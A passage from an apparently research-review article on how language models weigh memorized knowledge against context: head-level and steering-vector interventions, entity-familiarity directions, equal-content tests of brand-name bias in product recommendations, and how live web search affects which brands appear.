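and otherwise repeats the word. *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how much attention the head pays to the word and to the subject, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it then supports each answer. If *C*₁ is 2, *C*₂ is 1, *C*₃ is 1 and *C*₄ is 2, the two sides are about 7.4 and 5.4, so the model repeats the word. Changing these strengths can reverse the result without adding or removing any head.

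"Memory head" and "context head" are therefore better understood as descriptions of what a head does in a certain kind of prompt. This dependence on the prompt also makes it risky to adjust many heads at once, because changing an early head alters the input to later ones. When Gemma-2B was given a coherent false passage, it assigned the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing any one of them alone helped.

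#### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues' solution, Just Run Twice (JuICE), uses only heads that help in every type of conflict tested. The software saves the outputs of those heads during a normal run of the prompt, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. Because the copies come from an unmodified run, changes to early heads don't distort them.

The table shows average accuracy across the six kinds of facts when the aim was to give the true answer:

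| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2B, adjusted in one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2B, run twice | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, adjusted in one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, run twice | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

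The models almost never gave the true answer after a coherent false passage, but Li and colleagues' method recovered it nearly as often as when there was no passage. The false passage had changed the answer while leaving the memory intact. They chose the attention heads from just four examples about world capitals, and the same heads worked for the other kinds of facts.

The method can also push answers towards the context. On five other test sets, this raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma-2B and from 34.9% to 66.6% in Llama 2 7B. For either direction, someone must first decide which source the model should follow, because the method doesn't detect whether the document or the memory is wrong.

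### A single direction for following the context

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the point in a model that determines whether it answers from memory or from the context. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts with a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to answer only from it. They then ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, copying attention outputs from one run into the other.

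Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answers became readable only around layer 24. The model therefore seems to encode which source to use before it retrieves the answer.

Next, Minder and colleagues trained a vector **u** of length 1, which defines a direction in the running sum **h** after layer 16. They optimized it so that exchanging only the part of **h** along this direction between two runs would also exchange the answers. Once they had the vector, they could remove the instruction from the prompt and set the direction by hand:

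**h**′ = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** + *c***u**.

The first two terms remove **h**'s component along **u**, and the last term replaces it with a chosen amount, *c*. If **h** had two numbers, (3, 4), and **u** were (1, 0), setting *c* to −6 would give (−6, 4). In Llama, setting *c* to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made the model follow memory.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer for both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with the control vector and 95% with written instructions. The original instruct model, before fine-tuning, scored 73% with the same vector. The base model scored 0% when it saw only the question and passage, but the vector worked very well once the prompt included ten examples. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each needed their own vector, and those vectors also worked in the models' original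 versions.

These results suggest that the distinction exists before the special fine-tuning. The control worked better when the model could copy an answer than when it had to reason from a changed fact, so it may be less useful for weighing several reviews of a product.

### How far newer steering methods transfer

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a steering direction without fine-tuning. They averaged a model's internal state over questions paired with a contradicting passage, averaged it again over the same questions alone, and took the difference. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. On passages with swapped names, steering towards memory raised the share of memorized answers by 8 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model.

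Steering Llama with a direction learned from those passages worked much better on some datasets than others. It raised the share of memory-based answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Steering the opposite way, toward the documents, raised accuracy from 62% to 82% on a retrieval test that used deliberately false documents and counted their answers as correct. On CRAG, which uses longer and messier web passages, Llama gained only two points, and the other three models gained between one and 2.5.

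The direction also doesn't isolate conflict completely. Lou and colleagues made similar directions from passages that agreed with the model's memory or were irrelevant. On ParaConflict, these raised memory answers from 15.9% to 72.6% and 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the direction based on conflicting passages. Much of the effect may therefore come from how the model represents the presence of any passage. When there was no conflict, steering also lowered accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly, from 100% to between 81% and 98%, even when it favoured memory.

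Other methods adjust smaller parts of the internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* that changing one well-chosen feature sometimes worked better than changing a large batch. In Gemma 2 9B, the eight features they selected worked better together than any one of them did alone. The best results required changes in more than one layer, so a single direction may control the choice between memory and document without containing the whole mechanism.

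A direction's meaning can also vary between prompts. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked about one of them. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding the same vector at the same strength had opposite effects in two prompt formats with different answer words. All the facts were in the prompt, so this wasn't a conflict with memory, but the result is a reason to test a steering vector on each new kind of question.

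### Recognizing a name

A model may respond differently to a famous brand because it has stored facts about the brand or because it recognizes the name. Experiments outside marketing suggest that models represent recognition separately from those facts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognizes an entity, such as a film or an athlete. Changing these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. It also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt.

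Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish entities and 240 invented ones. The internal state just before the answer distinguished real names from invented ones in all four model families. In models adapted to Polish, it also correlated with how popular the real entities were, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. This supports the idea that a model learns degrees of familiarity from its training text.

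Brzezinka could also change Gemma 4 12B's behaviour by adjusting familiarity along one direction. Refusals rose from 24% to 100% for well-known entities and fell from 73% to zero for unknown ones. However, a model can recognise a name without having accurate knowledge about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that even a 1.5-billion-parameter Polish model distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. By a strict standard, that model answered correctly about none of 42 well-known entities, while the 11-billion-parameter version answered correctly about 19.

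Some of this recognition may begin very early in the network. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) links single neurons in the first few layers to names such as Oasis and the White House, though it marks some other matches as untrustworthy. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024) reports that older Llama 2 models reached the correct answer in earlier layers for questions about popular entities than for questions about obscure ones. The models also paid less attention to the key words in the questions about popular entities. If the same happened with product descriptions, a famous name could reduce the influence of the details beside it, but the paper tested only factual questions.

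### The missing test on recommendations

Nearly all of this research uses short factual prompts. No published experiment seems to trace a language model's brand preference through its attention heads or internal directions. Parikh measured answers and output probabilities. Chu and Hou measured the total effect of a brand name and left it to future work to determine how much comes from the name's frequency and how much from what the model has learned about the brand.

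The closest work concerns recommender systems, which use a person's history to predict what they will want. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) gave such a system invented profiles of users who prefer popular or unpopular items, to find internal features linked to popularity. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) identified a popularity direction and used it to adjust recommendations to each user's taste. These systems aren't language models, so the results don't show where a chatbot's preference for a brand comes from.

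Steering towards the context might not remove such a preference. In the prompt about Poland, only London appears in the false sentence, so copying from the context favours one answer. A shopping assistant's context often contains several brands, and attention heads that copy names could favour all of them. The preference could then come from familiarity with a name or from how the model interprets each description.

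To find which parts of the model contribute to a preference for a famous brand, researchers could give it the same description of a famous brand and an unknown one in separate runs, then copy internal states between the runs. Repeating the test with a better description of the unknown brand would show whether the same parts still matter when the evidence favours that brand.

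## When the evidence is equal, does the name decide?

An equal-content test can show whether a name affects a recommendation, without anyone looking inside the model. The test needs many repetitions, because answers vary by chance, and a balanced list order, because some models favour whichever option is listed first. With those precautions, any remaining difference comes from the name.

Three teams ran tests of this kind in 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Chu and Hou conclude that a famous name matters only when products are otherwise equal, and that any noticeable quality advantage outweighs it. Monaco and colleagues conclude that unknown brands face a steep barrier, which rewriting their pages can't overcome. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that a famous name can lower a product's ranking.

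### One famous brand among nine invented ones

Each list in Chu and Hou's first experiment contained one real skincare brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones, such as PureGlow Essence. To keep the invented names unfamiliar, they dropped any candidate that had more than 100 Google results or that made a model describe specific products. All ten products had the same price, ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered in English and Chinese. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas random picks would have chosen it 10% of the time.

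The researchers then compared the real brand with one invented brand at a time and gave the invented brand an advantage. The table shows how often it won:

| Type of advantage | No advantage | Smallest advantage tested | Larger advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75–77% |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 79–82% |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 87–90% |
| Ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 77–86% |

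The researchers drew a straight line between the first two results to estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with 0.075 more stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. They didn't test a rating advantage that small. Their estimate implies that the smallest they tested was 0.1 stars, so the true threshold could be anywhere below that.

Even an advantage of 0.1 stars is strong evidence when each product has 5,000 reviews. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, chance alone would produce gaps of only about 0.02 stars. Switching was therefore justified, and the result doesn't show how the models would respond to weak evidence.

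The three models also differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time in GPT-4o-mini and 83% in Gemini, but only 22% in Claude. Larger advantages raised Claude's figure to at most about 42.5%. Because the invented brand never won half the time in Claude, the threshold of 0.075 stars describes the average of the three models, not each one. Claude's lower figures also help explain why the pooled results level off at around 75%, since the other two models were already near their maximum.

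The pattern extends beyond skincare. When specifications were identical, the models also always chose Anker over invented brands of USB-C cable and Duracell over invented brands of battery. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brands beat Anker 43.4% of the time and Duracell 67.3% of the time.

### What "1.2% of the variance" means

In the last part of the experiment, Chu and Hou varied the specifications, brand name and list position, and calculated how much of the variation in rank each factor explained. Specifications accounted for 82.4%, position for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. Brand's share depends on how widely the researchers varied the specifications, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that names hardly matter.

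If a factor has two equally common settings, and changing from one to the other moves a product by *d* places, the factor contributes a variance of (*d*/2)². A famous name that raises a product by 2 places therefore contributes 1. If good specifications raise it by 8 places compared with bad ones, they contribute 16, and the name's share of the total is 1/17, or about 6%. If they raise it by only 2 places, the name's share is 50%, even though the name's effect is still 2 places.

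The average ranks, out of ten, show where the name mattered in the actual experiment:

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

With medium specifications, the real brand ranked about four places above the invented one. The invented brand's rank of 5.62 is close to the middle of the list, as expected if the other products had the same specifications. With high specifications both brands ranked first, so a better name couldn't improve the result, and with low specifications both were almost last. The 1.2% averages a large effect with medium specifications and almost no effect with high or low ones.

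The experiment also doesn't show whether models like the famous brand or distrust unknown names, because every comparison had one of each. Chu and Hou argue against general distrust because unknown brands won with only a small advantage, and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. The wins rule out strong distrust, but mild distrust could still decide every tie. The difference between Anker and Duracell suggests that the particular famous brand matters, although buyers may also have different concerns about cables and batteries. Separating the two explanations requires testing several real brands that are known to different degrees.

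### The same page under different names

Monaco and colleagues included such brands and used full product pages instead of short lists of specifications. They collected five pages from companies' official sites for each of 24 Italian shopping questions, such as which running shoe or pet insurance to choose, and removed the customer reviews. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked the five pages with web search off.

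One page in each set appeared under different names, while the other four stayed the same. The researchers chose a page that the models usually placed near the middle, so that it could move in either direction. They also varied the page order and the wording, which produced 38,400 rankings. The table shows how many places out of five the page gained:

| Comparison | Places gained |
|---|---|
| True brand and product name over invented ones | 0.44 |
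| True brand over invented brand, both with an invented product name | 0.30 |
| True product name over invented one, both under the true brand | 0.14 |
| Less-known real brand over invented brand | 0.19 |
| Better-known real brand over less-known real brand | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Rewritten text over original text | 0.02 (not significant) |

The page's average rank was 3.21 under the true name and 3.65 under the invented one, a gain of 0.44 places. For comparison, showing the page first instead of last improved its rank by 0.27 places. The true name improved the rank in all four models, by between 0.24 places in DeepSeek and 0.57 in GPT-5.5, and in all four sectors, by between 0.26 in sport and 0.68 in fashion and beauty.

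A real brand ranked above an invented one even when the real brand was relatively obscure and didn't make the product on the page. This suggests that being known at all matters more than being famous, but the evidence that fame doesn't matter is weak. The 95% interval for a better-known brand's advantage over a less-known one runs from −0.11 to 0.22 places, so fame could matter as much as being real, which gave a less-known brand a 0.19-place advantage over an invented one.

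The researchers also measured fame by all Google searches for a brand, including those unrelated to the product in question. By that measure, Zara is better known than Rochas even on a question about men's perfume. On the 14 questions where the models themselves rated the better-known brand as better known than the page's true brand, its advantage over the less-known brand was 0.15 places, which was still not significant.

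Models can sometimes identify a brand even after the names are changed. When the researchers masked every name and asked which brand the page belonged to, the models answered correctly 38% of the time, and they always identified the two pages by the cosmetics brand The Ordinary. The effect of the product name was larger on pages that models recognized more often (0.24 places) than on the others (0.03), although recognition wasn't related to the overall advantage of the true name. An invented product name may therefore do worse partly because the model detects that it is wrong.

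The rewrites tested whether better writing could compensate for an unfamiliar name. GPT-5.5 rewrote each page to make it better organized, more fluent or more authoritative, without adding or removing facts. The average gain was 0.02 places, and the interval rules out a gain above 0.05. This is consistent with Chu and Hou's finding that fabricated clinical claims can beat a famous brand, because those claims add apparent facts, which the rewrites did not.

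### When a name hurts

Chen and Koudas compared products with and without their real names. They combined 60 real questions about home internet or business software with profiles of five products. Each profile had 150 to 195 words and came with a short excerpt from another website. They masked or revealed the brand names and, separately, the names of the websites' publishers. They tested GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, small models they also used in their wider study of ChatGPT and Gemini.

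Every answer placed exactly three of the five products in its top three, so revealing the names couldn't benefit all brands at once. If one brand gains 20 points and another loses 20, the average change is zero. The researchers therefore used the root mean square of the changes:

change = √(average of (rate with names − rate without names)²).

In that example, with the other three brands unchanged, the result is about 13 points. The baseline for this measure was the change between two identical prompts, which reflects chance alone. Revealing brand names changed the rates 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did in the GPT model and 3.3 times as much in Gemini. For publisher names, the ratios were only 1.3 and 1.6.

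Gemini's higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that names influence it more. In a related test with fixed profiles, Gemini's repeated answers varied less than the GPT model's, so the same change would produce a larger ratio.

Seeing the name helped some companies and hurt others. In the GPT model, the US cable company Spectrum's rate of reaching the top three fell by 33 percentage points once the model saw its name. Google Fiber gained 12 points, and Loopio, a small vendor of proposal software, gained 16. Equal written facts don't amount to equal evidence for a reader who already knows the companies. Many of the internet questions were about fiber connections, and Spectrum is mainly known for cable, so the model may have associated the name with something relevant that the profile left out. In that case, ranking Spectrum lower could be reasonable.

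Chen and Koudas told the models that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information, and then rotated the names across the profiles. By Bayes' rule, a random label should change nothing. But with the GPT model, the same profile reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. For Gemini, the gap was 18 points. These figures compare the most and least favored names, so two typical names would differ less.

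This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that a name can have an unjustified effect, because the prompt explicitly removed the reason to use the name. The brands that gained from these random labels were largely the same ones that gained when the researchers revealed real names (correlation 0.81). The models' brand biases seem to carry over even when the name gives no information about the product.

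A brand's advantage also depends on the question. In answers collected over 90 days, a statistical model that scored each brand separately for each question correctly predicted which of two brands came first in 74% to 79% of pairs. A model that gave each brand a single score for all questions was right in 64% to 67%. This fits the idea that a name triggers specific associations, such as which company offers fiber, as well as general familiarity.

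The order of the evidence can matter as much as the names. Chen and Koudas gave models eight web sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. The GPT model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. For Gemini, position made almost no difference. If a test always lists the famous brand first, an order effect could therefore look like a name effect in the GPT model but not in Gemini.

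### When the evidence conflicts

Real choices rarely involve identical products. One hotel may be cheaper and another better reviewed, so the name could have more influence on the choice. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models choices among 179 real New York hotels and estimated how much each model valued price, quality and brand. Five models almost always chose the first hotel listed, so the preference analysis covers the other 23.

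Eleven of those models preferred all five large hotel chains to an independent hotel with the same price and measured quality. After Kireyev also accounted for the neighbourhood, the number fell to seven. GPT-5.4 had the largest preference, which was for Wyndham. The brand multiplied its odds of choosing the hotel by about 8.8 before the neighbourhood adjustment and 3.4 after it. Models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different companies.

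These hotels kept their own names, and a chain hotel may differ from an independent one in ways that the listing data miss. The results are therefore weaker evidence about names than a test with equal content would give. But the hotel study shows that a model can prefer certain brands even when it sees clear prices and review scores, if no hotel is better on everything.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, studied conflicting evidence about companies. They asked six models whether to buy or sell each of 427 large US stocks. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written fictional arguments on both sides, each predicting that the price would rise or fall by 5%. The models first saw equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling, and answered ten times per stock with the arguments in random order. The researchers measured how consistently a model chose one side:

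preference score = |buy answers − sell answers| / 10.

DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, while GPT-4.1 ranged only from 0.43 to 0.40. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1's preferences were fairly weak.

The experiment shows that some models make more consistent decisions about large companies. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for those companies, but the score is an absolute value, so a model that always recommended selling a large company would also score 1. Lee and colleagues also never put one company's arguments under another's name, so some of the consistency could come from the arguments themselves.

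The researchers then gave the models more arguments against their usual choice than for it. The models nearly always changed their answer when they saw only opposing arguments, but did so much less often when even a few supporting arguments were included. In one example, a model recommended buying the oil services company Halliburton after reading one argument for a 5% rise and two for a 5% fall, even though those arguments, taken at face value, add up to a 5% fall. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions of fact, where models readily accepted unopposed passages but often kept their own answer when passages conflicted.

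DeepSeek-V3 was confident when the arguments were balanced and became uncertain when most of them opposed its usual choice. GPT-4.1 did the reverse. Lee and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek experienced something like cognitive dissonance, but adding the log odds of the prior and the arguments would produce the same pattern. With balanced arguments, a strong prior gives a confident answer. Opposing arguments bring the total close to zero, where the two answers are about equally likely. A model with a weak prior starts near zero, and the same arguments make it more confident.

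A separate test concerned models' preference for betting against recent price trends, not for particular companies. The researchers kept the number of arguments equal but made the opposing ones predict larger price changes. Even when these predicted a change of 15% against 5%, most models switched less than 60% of the time. The researchers warn that reasoning models may simply add up the stated percentages, which would hide any preference.

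### Why the results differ

The three experiments on names used different rivals and different kinds of evidence:

| | Skincare lists | Italian product pages | Internet and software profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Nine invented brands | Four real brands | Four real brands, all masked or all named |
| Evidence | Ratings, prices and review counts | Full pages without reviews | Short profiles and outside excerpts |
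| Products equal to each other? | Yes, in the main test | No | No |
| Effect of the name | Large in a tie, often small otherwise | Moderate | Positive or negative |

The two experiments used lists of different lengths, so the share of rivals a product beat is easier to compare than its rank. With medium specifications, Chu and Hou's real brand beat about 94% of its rivals and the invented brand about 49%. In Monaco and colleagues' experiment, the page beat about 45% of its rivals under its true name and 34% under an invented one. The real name therefore added 45 percentage points when the products were tied and 11 when the pages contained real differences.

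If the name alone had decided the second experiment, the invented brand would have come last almost every time, because its four rivals all had real names. Its average rank was 3.65, so the models must have given considerable weight to the pages. The two results are compatible because a name can decide a tie completely and still have a moderate effect when the products differ. "Barrier" is a strong word for a loss of 0.44 places, although even a small loss matters to a company if the user sees only the top recommendation.

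The form of the evidence probably also matters. A model can easily compare two ratings, but five pages about running shoes require judgements about cushioning, weight and price, and beliefs about the brands can influence each judgement. Experiments with shopping agents support the point about ratings. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop, and had 30 people make the same kind of choice. A higher rating raised people's probability of choosing a product by 5 percentage points, and a lower price raised it by 9.4. The models reacted much more strongly to ratings, prices, list order and sales messages, with the largest effects above 90 percentage points.

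But a well-known name can still sway a model when the options are easy to compare. Claude usually kept the famous skincare brand even when its rival had a visibly better rating, and several of Kireyev's models preferred hotel chains even though they could see prices and review scores. How much a name matters depends on the model as well as the task.

Spectrum's loss is also compatible with the general advantage of known brands. A real name may benefit from familiarity when compared with an invented one, but against other real names it can gain or lose depending on the model's associations with each company. Chu and Hou chose incumbents that the models already recommended, so their experiment was unlikely to find a case where a famous name hurts.

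### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary the name, the form of the evidence and the size of the quality gap in one experiment, using the same models. The product could appear under a famous brand that the model rates highly, a famous brand that it rates poorly, an obscure real brand and an invented one. Half the prompts would present the facts as a table and half as a full page. The researchers could then estimate

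log odds of A over B = name effect of A − name effect of B + *w* · (evidence for A − evidence for B),

where *w* is the weight that the model gives to the evidence. If names only break ties, the name effects should be smaller than the effect of even a modest quality gap. If tables are simply easier to compare, *w* should be larger for tables than for pages, while the name effects stay the same. If familiarity is what matters, the obscure brand should do almost as well as the admired one, and the famous but poorly rated brand should still beat the invented one.

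Invented names are still an imperfect test because a model may treat them as suspicious as well as unfamiliar. Monaco and colleagues propose testing real companies founded after a model's training data ends. Researchers could also further train two copies of an open model, one on neutral mentions of an invented brand and the other on criticism of it. If both copies then ranked the brand higher than the original model did, familiarity alone would be enough to raise its ranking. If only the copy trained on neutral mentions did, what the model had learned about the brand would matter too.

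## Does live web search weaken the preference?

In the experiments on names, researchers chose the pages that the models read, whereas a generative search engine has to find its own. Its search could turn up brands that the model wouldn't have named from memory, or more text about the same famous brands. When Monaco and colleagues compared answers with search on and off, popular brands had almost the same advantage in both. It is harder to tell whether this is because the models ignored what they found or because the web favours the same brands.

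### From the question to the answer

A generative search engine decides whether to search, writes queries, receives pages, chooses which to cite and names brands in its answer. The model's pre-training bias can influence each of these steps.

A model that doesn't search the web has to answer from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four models searched when given the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT-5.3 searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Hidden instructions about when to search explain part of such differences. The older OpenAI model o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3's. But GPT-5.3 searched on only 169 prompts with o4-mini's instructions, so the model itself mattered more.

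Shopping questions probably trigger more searches than most. In a small sample of real prompts, *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that ChatGPT searched the web in response to 18 of 23 commercial requests but only 2 of 55 informational ones. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of Aiso Boost, which sells software for measuring how visible brands are in AI answers.

Chen and Koudas examined the later steps in three ways. Over 90 days in the summer of 2026, they sent 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day and collected 143,249 answers. They then replayed the questions through the developer interfaces, which for ChatGPT list the search queries and every page the search returned. They also tested the models' own knowledge by turning search off and asking each model which brands and websites it would recommend for every question.

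ChatGPT split each question into about four short queries, and 28% of the queries contained a brand that the user hadn't mentioned. A general question about internet providers can become a search for one company this way. ChatGPT wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases if the model had named that brand in the probe, and in 11% otherwise. Gemini put an unmentioned brand into only 5% of its queries.

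ChatGPT often searched again for companies it had found in the first round, so some of the names in its later searches may have come from web pages. Monaco and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at GPT-5.5's first search, which it writes before reading any page. The questions named no brands, so the names in that search must have come from memory. In travel, the first search contained 45% of the mentioned brands from the most popular fifth, but only 7% of those from the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The difference wasn't significant in sport or in fashion and beauty.

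The prior may also affect which pages the model cites. For each question, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. Websites the model had named in the probe ranked higher in the search results, and at equal rank they had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the citations, because a familiar website may also be useful for the question.

ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned, so memory can't produce a citation on its own, though it can produce a brand name. Among brands with equal support from cited pages, those the model had named in the probe had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in the answer that unnamed brands had.

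### Comparing answers with search on and off

Monaco and colleagues measured the combined result of all these steps. They used real Google searches in Italy to derive 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. Each question had four versions, three of which described the buyer. The researchers put every version to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar ten times with search on and ten times with it off, which produced 19,200 answers.

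The analysis covers 1,176 brands, each mentioned at least five times in its sector by at least one engine. The researchers measured popularity by monthly Google searches for the brand's name and fitted a straight line to the brands' mention rates. On average, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with live web search off and in 0.89 more with it on. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.07, so web search had little or no effect on the average slope.

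Most brands are relevant to only a few of the questions (a car rental company doesn't belong in an answer about cruises, for example), so an increase of less than one answer per hundred can be large in relative terms. With search on, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the engine.

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. Of the 12 combinations of engine and sector, four changed significantly:

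| Engine and sector | Slope with search off | Slope with search on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, insurance | 0.71 | 1.52 |
| Perplexity, insurance | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| GPT, travel | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity, sport | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| All engines and sectors | 0.87 | 0.89 |

So search strengthened the lean towards popular insurers and weakened it in two other cases.

Gemini's figures are harder to interpret because it searched in only 44% of the calls that allowed it to. Its slope was 0.95 in the calls where it searched, compared with 1.34 with search off, but a rough calculation suggests that this gap comes from which questions Gemini searched on, not from an effect of search. Gemini's overall slope was 0.04 higher with search allowed than with search off. If the calls without a search gave the same answers as they would have with search off, the whole increase came from the 44% that searched, so search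 raised the slope in those calls by about 0.09. Gemini probably searched more often on questions where popular brands had a smaller advantage to begin with.

### Memory or the web?

Monaco and colleagues conclude that retrieval doesn't counteract the brand bias in the model's memory. This correctly describes the average result, but it doesn't show that memory causes the bias in answers with search on, because the retrieved pages may favour popular brands just as strongly.

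Suppose that a share *w* of the brand mentions with search on comes from retrieved pages and the rest from memory. Then, roughly,

slope with search on = (1 − *w*) · slope from memory + *w* · slope from the web.

If both slopes on the right are 0.87, the result is 0.87 whatever the value of *w*, so a model that ignored the web would give the same result as one that relied only on the web.

Perplexity's insurance answers show that search can create the preference. With search off, Perplexity almost never named an insurer, so it had hardly any preference to carry over. With search on, its slope was 0.97, slightly above the average for all engines. Memory could still have influenced the searches, but the model mostly named insurers only when it had web pages to read.

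Comparisons between repeated answers to the same question also suggest that web search affects which brands appear. On all three engines, answers with more similar search queries shared more brands, even after the researchers removed brand names from the queries. If brands came only from memory, the overlap should be about the same whatever the engine searched for, and the researchers acknowledge that the result is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

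Some of the brands that Gemini mentioned appeared in none of the sources it returned. The most popular fifth of brands made up 39.7% of these unmatched mentions, almost the same as their 40.2% share of mentions that did match a source. The least popular fifth made up a larger share of the unmatched mentions, 14.0% compared with 6.8%. This suggests that memory did not mainly add famous names, since that would have made the unmatched brands more popular than the others.

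Researchers have largely not measured how strongly the retrieved pages favour famous brands, and studies of websites give only indirect evidence. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google's generative engines were less likely than its traditional search to retrieve pages from popular websites. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found a small difference in the same direction, with 38% of the websites in ordinary Google results among the 1,000 most visited, compared with 34% for Google's AI Overviews. However, Amani and colleagues report that models strongly prefer popular pages when choosing what to cite. These findings don't show which brands the pages recommend, since a little-known review site can still recommend Nike.

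Much of the preference probably comes through reviews and articles on other companies' websites. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI search relies on such third-party sources far more than Google does. Monaco and colleagues found that 36.2% of the brand mentions they checked matched only third-party pages. Established brands are likely to have more of this coverage.

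Web search can also return the kind of text that formed the model's preference. In *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of 11,000 mostly factual queries. Many models are also trained on Wikipedia, so its pages may repeat what the model has already learned.

Changing the model could reduce the bias if it comes mainly from the model's memory. But if it comes mainly from the web, even a model with no brand preferences of its own would keep recommending popular brands.

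### Brand names without a cited page

Chen and Koudas found that for 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands not named in the question, no cited page named the brand. Monaco and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. With search on, the brand's name appeared in at least one returned source for 95.5% of mentions by GPT and 97.3% by Perplexity. For Gemini the figure was 60.9%, and the researchers couldn't verify another 24.9%.

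Chen and Koudas checked only cited pages, while Monaco and colleagues checked all the sources that the engine returned. In Chen and Koudas's study, a brand with no support in the cited pages could therefore have come from one of the roughly 23 pages that ChatGPT consulted but didn't cite. Amani and colleagues found that a non-trivial share of claims could be traced to search results that the answer didn't cite. This difference in the pages checked may not explain the whole gap, however, because Monaco and colleagues report an average of only 4.6 sources per GPT answer.

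The models also behaved differently. GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of the calls that allowed it, while GPT-5.4 nano, the smaller model that Chen and Koudas used for ChatGPT, cited no sources in 31% of its collected answers. If the 46% includes those answers, every brand in them counts as unsupported. Chen and Koudas also could not analyse about a third of the cited pages.

Neither percentage shows how many names came from memory. The 95.5% doesn't rule out memory, because a model that searches for Verizon will find pages that mention Verizon.

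Even a citation directly after a claim can be misleading. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one in every passage they gave to small open models. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify still came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory carried a citation, although no passage contained the original value.

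The same substitution could show more directly how often a recommended brand comes from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested only factual questions, and a false date is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar brand in a list of recommendations.

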